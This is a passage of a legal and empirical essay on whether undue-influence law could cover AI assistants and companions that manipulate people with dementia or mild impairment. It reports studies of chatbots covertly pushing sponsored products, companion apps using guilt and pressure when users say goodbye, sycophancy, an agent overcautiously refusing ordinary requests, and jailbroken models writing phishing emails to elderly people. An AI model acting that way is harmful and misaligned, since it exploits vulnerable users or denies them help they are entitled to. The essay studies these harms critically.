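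### Who is watching

Users and carers agree much more about companies than about the family. In the Cardiff survey, both groups gave their highest ratings to storing little personal data, being open about what the app collects, and letting people delete it. Privacy came up in all 17 Canadian interviews, and intrusive monitoring in seven. One carer wanted firm limits so that a robot would not see people in the shower or on the toilet. Dosso and colleagues had shown participants a summary of issues from existing policies, which may have prompted some of these concerns. Seven participants asked who is liable when a robot causes harm, and five mentioned deception.

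*The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026), an interview study about using chatbots to screen for cognitive disorders, found that younger carers worried more about privacy than older people did. This may partly reflect how well people understand the risk. One of Meng and colleagues' participants felt uneasy when an app notified him that it was recording him, because he did not know what that meant. Another user did not fully understand a warning to leave a matter to her family, but she obeyed it.

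Monitoring also creates work for the person who receives the alerts. A 64-year-old wife told Chang and colleagues that messages about her husband's driving would only stress her, but that she also did not want him to hurt anybody.

Treder and colleagues asked how important it was to use an app for therapy alongside sessions with a carer or doctor, rather than alone. Carers overwhelmingly rated this as important, while people with dementia tended to rate it either high or low. The split resembles the one over family approval, but people may feel differently about money than about therapy. Only two of the 15 people with dementia said they had ever used a language model. Because the survey was anonymous, some respondents may also have been placed in the wrong group. One comment listed under people with dementia is about "my mum who has dementia", and with only 15 respondents in that group, even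 two or three misplaced carers could change the results.

### Is the risk highest when impairment is mild?

These findings suggest that an assistant may be most dangerous to people with mild impairment, because they use it more and nobody checks what they do with its advice. Research on money supports this, since missed payments become more common years before a dementia diagnosis. People at this stage may also hide their difficulties, as Lee and colleagues saw, which makes problems harder for others to notice.

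People with cognitive decline may not notice their own difficulties. Most of the healthy participants in the storyboard study were confident they would recognise their own decline, or that their families would step in. But one participant described a 92-year-old mother-in-law who had knocked off about four wing mirrors and kept driving. Her children said nothing, and she stopped only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car. Lee and colleagues likewise met people who described themselves as competent and in charge but skipped meals, cancelled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings they could trip over. People's statements about what they would accept from an assistant, or how they expect to use it, are therefore a poor guide to what they will do.

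However, there are good reasons to doubt the inference. Psychiatrists expect vulnerability to manipulation to rise with the severity of a person's deficits, so each conversation may be riskier for someone with severe impairment, even if she has fewer conversations. A woman who does whatever she is told is safe only while the person telling her is trustworthy. Meng and colleagues also learned about severe impairment only from doctors and relatives who had a stable relationship with the patient and knew how the patient used technology, so they were bound to find carers mediating between the AI and the user. A person with severe impairment who lived alone with a phone would probably never have entered the study.

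None of the five studies measured harm, so they cannot show which stages are riskiest. They better support the narrower claim that the danger is greatest when someone with impaired judgment acts on what an assistant says and nobody else knows. This is probably most common in mild impairment, but it can happen at any stage.

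## Experiments on how AI systems influence people

Experiments can show whether an assistant changes what people decide, which interviews cannot. Several from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to undue influence. They test, for example, how well a chatbot sells things or how it reacts when a user wants to stop talking. None of them set out to enrol people with MCI or dementia. Other researchers have studied how people with cognitive decline respond to scams and handle money, but those studies did not involve AI. Predicting how an assistant would affect Ruth therefore requires inference from both kinds of research.

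### How persuasive a chatbot can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who were paid to prepare and could win cash bonuses.

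| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat on a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and a typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited a model to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 such claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner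 had made things up.

The last experiment involved real money. A model and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Persuasion of this kind is not in itself undue influence, since a fundraiser who explains what a pound can buy leaves the donor free to refuse. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months. But a contract signed on the day of the conversation would still be in force after the effect had faded.

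### When the assistant works for a seller

In version A of Ruth's case, the developer earns a commission on the annuity. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a similar conflict of interest on 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

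| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

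The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This suggests that disclosing a commission may not be enough to protect Ruth, who might also forget the disclosure. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but almost nobody noticed it.

The stakes were low, however, and people would probably think harder about $60,000 than about a novel. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded were no more inclined to do so than the rest. After Salvi and colleagues told participants about the sponsorship, the share of the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

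The chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies, and all five sold the sponsored books about equally well. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests whether a model behaves better when its instructions tell it to be loyal to the user. Greenwood built the test for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, with 40 scenarios about consumers and seven about businesses. In one scenario, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent would earn a 3% commission on certain brands. To pass, the agent must not let the commission affect its recommendation, and it must either disclose the commission or leave those brands out.

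Seven rule-based scorers each check one duty. One looks for a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?" before a purchase. Another checks for the influence of vendor payments, partly by using labels that the test's author attached to the scenario. A language model then compares the whole answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old OpenAI model, after giving it a written list of its duties and the limits of its authority. Only three of the 47 scenarios included a conflict with a vendor for the scorer to judge, and the model passed all three. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because an agent that failed half of such tests would still pass three in a row one time in eight. An earlier version of the software also recorded passes in scenarios with no conflict to detect, an error Greenwood later corrected.

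The model failed seven of the 40 consumer scenarios, each time because it was too cautious and refused a reasonable request. For instance, it refused to recommend a restaurant to a hungry user because its instructions authorised purchases only from Apple and Amazon. An assistant this cautious would be of little use to someone who needs help with everyday tasks.

Together, the two studies suggest that models largely follow their instructions, whether to sell or to be loyal. Ruth's nephew writes those instructions in version B.

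### Influence over several weeks

A person who uses the same assistant every day may come to trust it more than a chatbot she is using for the first time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general chatbot to get used to for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

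The quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the quiet persuasion would produce a shift of one percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change its users' politics in secret. But the effect was small mainly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Although the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of that change remained three weeks later.

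An assistant that pays someone's bills would have far more chances to talk about money. Ruth might even bring up her savings herself, so the reassuring result for politics may not apply to her.

### Keeping the user in the conversation

Companion apps earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or suggesting that the user needs permission to leave.

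Five of the apps used such tactics in 37% of their replies overall, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app can work without them.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. The companion replied with one of six messages, and participants could then leave or continue.

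| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

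People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of those who replied, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, some reassuring the chatbot.

An extra minute of chat does little harm, and the farewell was not entirely genuine because the researchers had told participants to send it. The audit is more relevant to undue influence because it shows commercial products responding with emotional pressure when a user clearly wants to stop. Affection and coercion are both among the tactics that Californian courts must consider. Users also describe gentler pressure to keep talking. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman recalled that her companion followed everything she said with another question.

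Developers have a commercial reason to limit these tactics. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. This incentive probably would not protect someone who forgets the pressure by the next day.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is hard to measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" It also warns that scores depend on how a question is worded, and that researchers often have another model do the scoring without checking its scores against human opinion. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analyses 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models and reports little sycophancy on average. The more sycophantic responses tended to be less truthful, but a single automated judge rated sycophancy and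 truthfulness at the same time.

The effect of sycophancy on people's decisions is even less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,500 people for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while others decided without one.

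The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. Even a version instructed to be more sycophantic did not drive people further apart than no chatbot. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

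On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate, probably because they learned something from its arguments and allowed for its tendency to agree. This evidence of benefit is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a sycophantic assistant always misleads its users.

This is less reassuring for people with cognitive decline, because allowing for flattery requires knowing that chatbots flatter and remembering it at the right moment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot shifted people's initial leaning less if they rarely used AI, perhaps because they took its agreement at face value. Most people over 65 rarely or never use chatbots.

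### Scams and cognitive decline

Only one of the AI experiments focused on older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 older volunteers one to three mock phishing emails that AI models had written. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

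The study had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it does not show that AI makes scams more effective. The volunteers came from a seniors' community and a computer club. They knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Heiding and Lermen do not report testing anyone's memory or thinking.

Studies that tested these things used no AI. In Yu, Mottola and colleagues' *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), researchers invented a government agency and contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area about suspicious activity on their benefits file. Their average age was 86, and 82 had dementia.

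| Response to the fake agency | With dementia (82 people) | Without dementia (562 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer the phone or call back | 63 (77%) | 378 (67%) |
| Responded but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 4 (5%) | 93 (17%) |
| Went along without scepticism or gave information | 15 (18%) | 91 (16%) |

People with dementia were less likely to respond, but 15 of the 19 who did went along with the caller, compared with only about half of the others who responded. These differences roughly cancel out, so the last row shows almost no difference between the two groups. Nineteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the figures suggest that people with dementia were partly safe because the caller could not reach them, which would not protect them from an assistant that already talks to them every day.

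The evidence on milder decline is mixed. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* cites research in which older adults with mild cognitive impairment were more likely to fall for scams. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, questioned 50 older people in Japan with cognitive decline and 51 without. Among those with decline, people who did better on a cognitive test scored as more vulnerable on a scam questionnaire. The researchers suggest that someone with more severe impairment may not understand a scam well enough to fall for it.

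This would support the idea that the risk peaks in mild impairment, but the study is weak evidence for it. Even the most impaired participants could manage their daily activities, so the study provides little evidence about severe dementia. Ueno and colleagues used a questionnaire about how people would react instead of observing them, and its nine original questions hardly measured the same thing (internal consistency was 0.34, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). They dropped three questions to improve the consistency.

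Another study shows that such questionnaires can be uninformative. In *Practical judgment in aging*, Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026) asked 93 older adults what they would do about everyday problems with money, health and safety. The 30 people with MCI scored an average of 34.4 out of 45, compared with 37.3 for people without any cognitive problems, but did not rate themselves as more susceptible to scams. Across the whole group, people with better judgment rated themselves as slightly more susceptible. Reports from relatives and friends were more informative. The people they described as having poor judgment were also more likely to have fallen for a scam or come close to it.

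Some people with memory loss notice that it is affecting how they handle money. *Subjective Cognitive Decline and Excessive Spending in WALLET study participants* (Flores, Hall and Lichtenberg, 2025) examined a year of bank statements from 83 older adults with early memory loss. Excessive spending was more common among the 25 who said that memory loss was affecting their financial decisions than among the 58 who said it was not. An assistant could therefore learn something useful by asking users whether they have noticed such effects, though it should not rely on the answer.

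### Would impairment make AI more persuasive?

Some of the evidence suggests that a chatbot that can persuade a healthy adult would have even more power over someone with a failing memory. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the topic.

The effect on people with cognitive decline depends on why a large number of claims is persuasive. If the sheer number impresses people, those who cannot check the claims may be easier to persuade. If persuasion requires following and remembering the arguments, a long answer might confuse them instead. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. An AI companion that uses affection or guilt also relies much less on the user's memory than one that argues.

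Researchers can study an assistant's influence without exposing patients to manipulation by having it talk to a simulated user. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) presents a language model that plays a person with Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen experts in dementia care rated 112 of its responses and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. *DemMA* (2026) describes a simulated patient that repeats itself, contradicts its own memories and loses track of time, with symptoms that depend on the type and stage of dementia.

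A developer could run thousands of conversations between its assistant and such a simulated user, and count how often the user agrees to buy something. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. They would help catch an assistant that pushes too hard, but a simulated user that sounds right to experts may still give in more or less easily than a real person.

### Evidence of benefit

The psychologist Julian De Freitas, who led the research on farewells, also sees good uses for companions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* summarises his 2025 commentary "AI Companions for Dementia". He points out that a person can repeat herself to a companion without fear of annoying anyone. The companion could also remind her to eat or take her medicine, suggest activities when she is listless, and record changes in her sleep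 or language.

According to the summary, short daily conversations with a chatbot over one week eased loneliness, especially in people who were already very isolated. In what appears to be the same research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people start to see less of their friends. Nothing in the summary suggests that the participants had dementia.

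Heavier use may have a different effect. Auren Liu of the MIT Media Lab told the online magazine Think Global Health that in her studies the most isolated users spent the longest talking to chatbots and became lonelier over time. The chatbots may not have caused this, since people who are becoming lonelier may also turn to them more. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways companions might harm their users, for example because the relationship has no natural end, but presents these as hypotheses for others to test.

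People may also value a companion they know is a bot. One romance scam victim told Think Global Health that the bot did not really love them but texted every morning, while their children did not call even once a month. Taking the bot away would stop the scam but would not relieve the victim's loneliness.

De Freitas wants regulators to oversee companions marketed to older adults and to scrutinise advertising that blurs the line between wellbeing and medical treatment. He also calls for surveys of actual companion users and trials of the products on sale. His own audit supports the call for product trials. Two apps marketed as companions can differ as much as Flourish and PolyBuzz, so a successful trial of one is little evidence about the other.

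## Can the law of undue influence apply to an AI assistant?

There seems to be no reported judgment on undue influence by an AI assistant, so any answer has to build on older cases and legal scholarship. Salvi and colleagues showed that a chatbot instructed to sell can change what people buy. To undo a purchase, a court would need to know more, including who exerted the influence, why the buyer trusted them and what she gave up.

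Scholars raised the question before today's assistants existed. In a blog post, the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018) suggested that undue influence might give consumers a defence against contracts made with the help of algorithms. Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead explored whether the doctrine could adapt to such contracts in the *Journal of Equity* (LexisNexis, volume 14, part 3). They worried that people rely on algorithms instead of deciding for themselves because algorithms seem trustworthy.

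*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, by the Australian law professors Paterson and Bant (2026), addresses the question most directly. *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*, a page from CAIDE, the Melbourne research centre Paterson directs, describes the article as an exploration of whether and how the doctrine can respond to dealings between AI services and consumers. Paterson and Bant accept that these services can improve people's decisions through expertise and personalisation, but see a risk of undue influence on users' choices. They point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. If humans define the purposes, a court can at least examine the role of those humans.

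### Who is the influencer?

An assistant cannot own money or defend a lawsuit, so a judge could not order it to give Ruth her $60,000 back, and someone else has to be responsible for its advice. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares AI programs to agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. Because the programs create risks but have no humanlike intentions, Ayres and Balkin argue that the people and companies who design, offer or use them should be responsible.

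They also argue that replacing a human agent with a program should not lighten anyone's duty. Suppose the developer had employed a man to phone Ruth every day for six weeks, pay her bills and recommend the annuity. A court would probably treat his influence as the company's, much as the Court of Appeal held the bank to its official's advice in *Bundy*. It is hard to see why the company should be better off because software did the same job.

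Often more than one company is involved. Ayres and Balkin describe one company training a model, a second adapting it and a third offering it to the public, and they propose that each company's duty depend on its role. If only the third company earned the commission on Ruth's annuity, it would be odd to treat the first as the party that influenced her.

An assistant that pays Ruth's bills is supposed to have Ruth as its principal, the person it acts for. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that developers keep a persistent, extensive and hidden influence over how AI agents behave, although they do not control everything. A developer might therefore object that nobody at the company chose to recommend an annuity to Ruth. Whether that matters depends on how much intention the doctrine requires.

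### Does anyone have to intend the influence?

English judges have not settled whether undue influence requires a wrongful act, even when the influencer is human. If Lord Justice Mummery was right that it does not, software's lack of intentions is no obstacle to applying the law. Lord Nicholls thought that somebody must have misused their influence. A developer could do that by letting its assistant steer people towards a product that earns the developer a commission, even if no employee had ever heard of Ruth.

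Ayres and Balkin offer two ways to fill the gap. Courts can treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, or they can ask whether the people behind it met an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of their state of mind. Ayres and Balkin apply these ideas to defamation and copyright, so extending them to undue influence is a further step. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would attribute that conduct to humans or companies without making the AI a legal person.

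The Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2* shows why looking for a state of mind can be awkward. After an error on Quoine's platform, B2C2's software made cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. They looked to the programmer, which made sense because the software was deterministic and always did the same thing in the same circumstances. That approach is harder to apply to most AI assistants, because they are not deterministic and their programmers cannot foresee each reply.

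In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou consider whether unconscionability would work better than undue influence. Under this related doctrine, courts refuse to uphold a bargain in which one side exploited the other's serious disadvantage. Cheong and Zou conclude that judges would have to change the doctrine for contracts made by algorithms, and they propose statutory versions as an alternative.

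The presumption of undue influence avoids much of this difficulty. Ruth would have to prove a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation, but not what anybody was thinking.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that proof of intention is unnecessary because a program has no freedom of speech to protect. The law often requires such proof for human speakers so that fear of liability does not silence innocent people. They are right about the program, but removing the requirement could still harm its users. A developer that feared lawsuits might stop its assistant from discussing money with anyone who seemed forgetful. People with mild impairment would then lose the plain explanations that they need more than most.

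### Can a person have a confidential relationship with a product?

An AI assistant can give users advice about their own affairs and have a great deal of information about them. This makes trusting it different from trusting a car's brakes, which does not create a confidential relationship with the manufacturer. Courts presume influence automatically in some relationships, such as solicitor and client, but no court has added software to them. Ruth would therefore have to prove her trust from the facts, as Mr Bundy did.

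Ruth has talked to the assistant for six weeks, it pays her bills, and she may have stopped checking them, all of which could help her case. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, suggests that courts look at how a company markets and designs an AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. A developer that advertises its assistant as "your money adviser" would invite more trust than one whose general chatbot Ruth had decided to treat as an adviser. But users can also trust an assistant that was never advertised this way. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, users expect an AI agent to put their interests first, protect their private information and give a truthful account of its actions.

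In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the family law scholar Clare Huntington argues that people are in a relationship with an AI companion because they experience it as one, even though the companion feels nothing in return. Humans of all ages have a drive to attach to others, and attachment makes them vulnerable. She cites Harry Harlow's experiments, in which baby monkeys clung to a soft dummy for fifteen hours a day even when a wire dummy supplied their milk.

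Huntington then argues that the state already regulates close relationships. Family law supports good ones and intervenes in abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. She sees a similar imbalance between users and the companies that design AI companions to encourage attachment, and thinks lawmakers who don't address it are choosing to leave power with the companies. In an interview for Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she says that people who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot are really in one with a technology company. Courts would need to accept a similar view before they could treat Ruth's trust in the assistant as trust in its developer.

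Huntington acknowledges that family law does not fit AI companions perfectly, because it does not regulate friendships and a companion may be more like a friend than a spouse. She answers that lawmakers can borrow its principles without letting users sue under it. She also distinguishes a friend who offers mental health advice, whom the law leaves alone, from a therapist, who sells that advice and needs a licence. The same distinction would suit financial advice, since a friend who mentions annuities does not earn a commission.

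But attachment and reliance do not always go together. A lonely man may love his companion and ignore its investment advice, while Ruth may feel no affection for the assistant she has trusted with her bank account. Reliance matters more for undue influence over money, so Huntington's argument explains how an assistant could gain power over a user but does not prove that it did.

Huntington (2026) asks in a later essay, *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, whether people can appoint an AI companion as their health care proxy, to make medical decisions for them when they no longer can. One woman in Chang and colleagues' study wanted to give a bot a similar role in her legal paperwork. If the law allowed this, the companion would hold a formal position of trust, and American courts normally assume a confidential relationship in such cases.

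### What counts as a benefit?

A commission is the clearest example of a benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty to the customer. Software cannot agree to such a duty or pay a penalty for breaking it, so the duty would have to fall on the company.

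Companion apps also take money directly from users. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. If a companion had coaxed a person with dementia into spending that much, the developer would have received the money and would clearly be the party that should return it. But an ordinary monthly subscription at a fair price should need no more explanation than a solicitor's reasonable fees.

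Developers can also gain from continued use, through advertising or data. That gives them a motive for the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. But a court cannot return the time a user spent with an assistant, so continued use is more useful as evidence of why a developer designed the assistant as it did than as a benefit for the court to take away.

Some providers have no such financial motive. Huntington reports that New York's State Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older people for free. The agency would earn nothing if a companion persuaded a user to buy an annuity. That would make the purchase easier to defend against a claim of undue influence, even if the annuity was a poor choice for the user.

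### What transaction is there to set aside?

Ruth's annuity is a contract, so a court could in principle undo it. It could also undo a gift, such as money an AI companion persuaded a user to send to its developer or to a charity. Wills are harder to challenge in England because the presumption of undue influence does not cover them. In *Re MacDougall* (2026), the judge had to consider both a will and lifetime gifts. As Trusts and Estates' *Led but not driven* explains, a relationship that raises the presumption for a gift may not help someone who challenges the will.

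Faraoni (2026), in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, examines whether existing English doctrines would invalidate contracts that people sign under the influence of manipulative AI. He looks beyond the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some forms of manipulation, because the Act does not apply in the UK and because people may sign contracts under such influence even where it is illegal.

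Thongbue Wongbandue signed nothing, and no court could have set aside his decision to leave for the station.

### Version A: the developer earns a commission

In version A, Ruth would first have to prove that she relied on the assistant for decisions about money. Her position would resemble Mr Bundy's if she had asked it whether to buy the annuity and treated its answer as final. If she had only used it to fill in the forms for a product she had already chosen, she would be closer to Mrs Morgan, whose bank manager never went beyond ordinary banking.

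She would then need to show that the purchase calls for an explanation. An annuity can be sensible at 78, since it provides an income that she cannot spend too early. A court would want to know how much of her savings the $60,000 represented, how the product's cost compared with others, and how soon she could withdraw her money. The purchase would look suspicious if she had savings of $70,000 and faced heavy charges for early withdrawal, but not if she had $900,000 and the price was competitive.

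If she proved both facts, the developer would have to rebut the presumption. There is good reason to put this burden on the developer, because it usually holds the record of the conversations and can produce it much more easily than a woman who does not remember what the assistant told her.

The record might show that Ruth had raised the idea herself and that the assistant had compared several products fairly. The developer could also repeat the conversation many times without the commission arrangement to see whether the assistant still recommended the same annuity, a test that isn't possible when the alleged influencer is a person. The test would be imperfect, because the developer may have changed the model since, and a simulated Ruth would not respond exactly like the real one.

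Disclosing the commission should count for little on its own, since the labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment made no significant difference. Advice from someone outside the company would be stronger evidence if it left her free to refuse. A second chatbot from the same developer would not be independent.

California's statutory factors also support an objective standard of the kind that Ayres and Balkin favour, because they include whether the influencer knew or should have known that the person was vulnerable. Ruth would not need to find an employee who had read her messages, and six weeks of repeated questions might be enough to meet that standard. But the statute defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion", and listing the sponsored annuity first, without pressing her, might not qualify.

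Even if Ruth won this argument, she might not get her $60,000 back. Her contract is with the insurance company, but it was the assistant that talked to her for six weeks. Under the English rules for banks, a party that did not exert the influence can often keep a contract unless it had reason to be suspicious. The insurer could hardly deny knowing about a commission it paid, but it might not have known that Ruth depended on the assistant. If the contract remained valid and the commission was 5%, recovering the commission from the developer would get her $3,000. She would need a different kind of claim to get compensation for the rest.

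### Version B: the nephew writes the instructions

The claim against the nephew in version B is much more conventional. He would have used the assistant as someone else might use a forged letter or a hired salesman, and the doctrine doesn't excuse people who persuade through an instrument. California's statute includes controlling the information that reaches the victim among its tactics. If he instructed the assistant to praise the annuity and play down its charges, those instructions would give the court better evidence than it has in most family disputes.

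He might argue that Ruth trusted the assistant, not him. That defence would be weak if she let him set up the account because she relied on him for such things. If she did not know he had written the instructions, he exploited her trust in a source she believed to be neutral.

It is harder to say whether the developer is like the bank in *Etridge*. Neither exerts the influence, but both provide a service that allows it to take effect, and both could take precautions. However, courts make banks take precautions by refusing to enforce guarantees, and the developer in version B has no contract with Ruth over the annuity that a court could refuse to enforce. The insurer is much closer to the bank's position.

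| | Bank in *Etridge* | Insurer in version B | Developer in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to enforce the disputed contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it can see | One person guaranteeing another's debts | Ruth's application | The nephew's instructions and perhaps the conversations |
| What it risks by ignoring warning signs | Losing the guarantee | Losing the annuity contract, if courts extended the rule | Nothing under this doctrine |

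The case for precautions is in one way stronger against the developer than against a bank, because a bank cannot hear what a couple say at home, while a developer may have the whole conversation on its servers. But reading it would seriously intrude on users' privacy, which users in the Cardiff survey and the Canadian interviews cared about a great deal.

The UK Supreme Court's preference for a simple trigger in *Waller-Edwards* suggests a way round this problem. A developer could be put on inquiry whenever someone other than the user has written instructions about the user's money. The developer could check for such instructions without reading any conversations. The rule would also catch many honest relatives, such as a daughter who sets up an assistant to remind her mother about the gas bill, but the court accepted a similar drawback in *Waller-Edwards*.

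Some lawyers doubt that the bank rules work even for banks. In *UKSC on undue influence* (2025), an email discussion of *Waller-Edwards*, the barrister Matthew Hoyle wrote that the rules make little sense except, cynically, as an easy way for banks to defeat claims, and called for financial regulation instead. The Oxford law professor Robert Stevens replied that explaining a transaction does not free someone who is under another's influence. He thought persisting with a clearly bad deal after legal advice was probably the best sign of undue influence a lender would ever get. *Box ticking justice* (2025) also criticises the procedure as box-ticking and suggests more collaborative methods, inspired by the role of banks in fighting financial crime.

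These criticisms apply more strongly to Ruth, who may follow an explanation and forget it within the hour. A developer that copied the bank's steps could get a signed form and a good defence without making her any safer. But a developer would need to use Stevens's warning sign carefully, because treating every bad deal as proof of undue influence would take away a competent adult's freedom to make one.

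### Is this the right doctrine at all?

Many of the harms people fear from AI assistants involve no transfer of property. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes an AI companion that gradually shifts a user's political beliefs towards intolerance. It finds significant gaps in how UK law would deal with this and three other cases. Undue influence law would not apply to the companion case, because the user has made no gift or contract.

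English courts have other powers over people who control a vulnerable adult. Law Journals' *Crossfield v Jackson* describes a case in which a local authority obtained an injunction to protect a man's parents from his allegedly threatening and controlling behaviour, although neither parent lacked capacity under the *Mental Capacity Act*. A court might make a similar order against a company whose AI companion was isolating a user from her family. That would be a new use of the power, and someone would first have to notice the problem and bring it to court.

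Another objection is that courts act too late. *Re MacDougall* concerned nine transactions or groups of transactions over some 15 years, and the judgment runs to 143 pages. Few people with dementia could wait for such a process or afford it. A challenge can start sooner if a relative or adviser spots the transaction while the person is alive, and the risk of having to return money may make developers more careful. But that risk deters them less when each user loses only a little. As Figueroa says of advertising in companion chats, the damage may look trivial in a single case and still be large across all users. If a developer gained $20 from each of a million people, it would make $20 million, and few of those people would sue.

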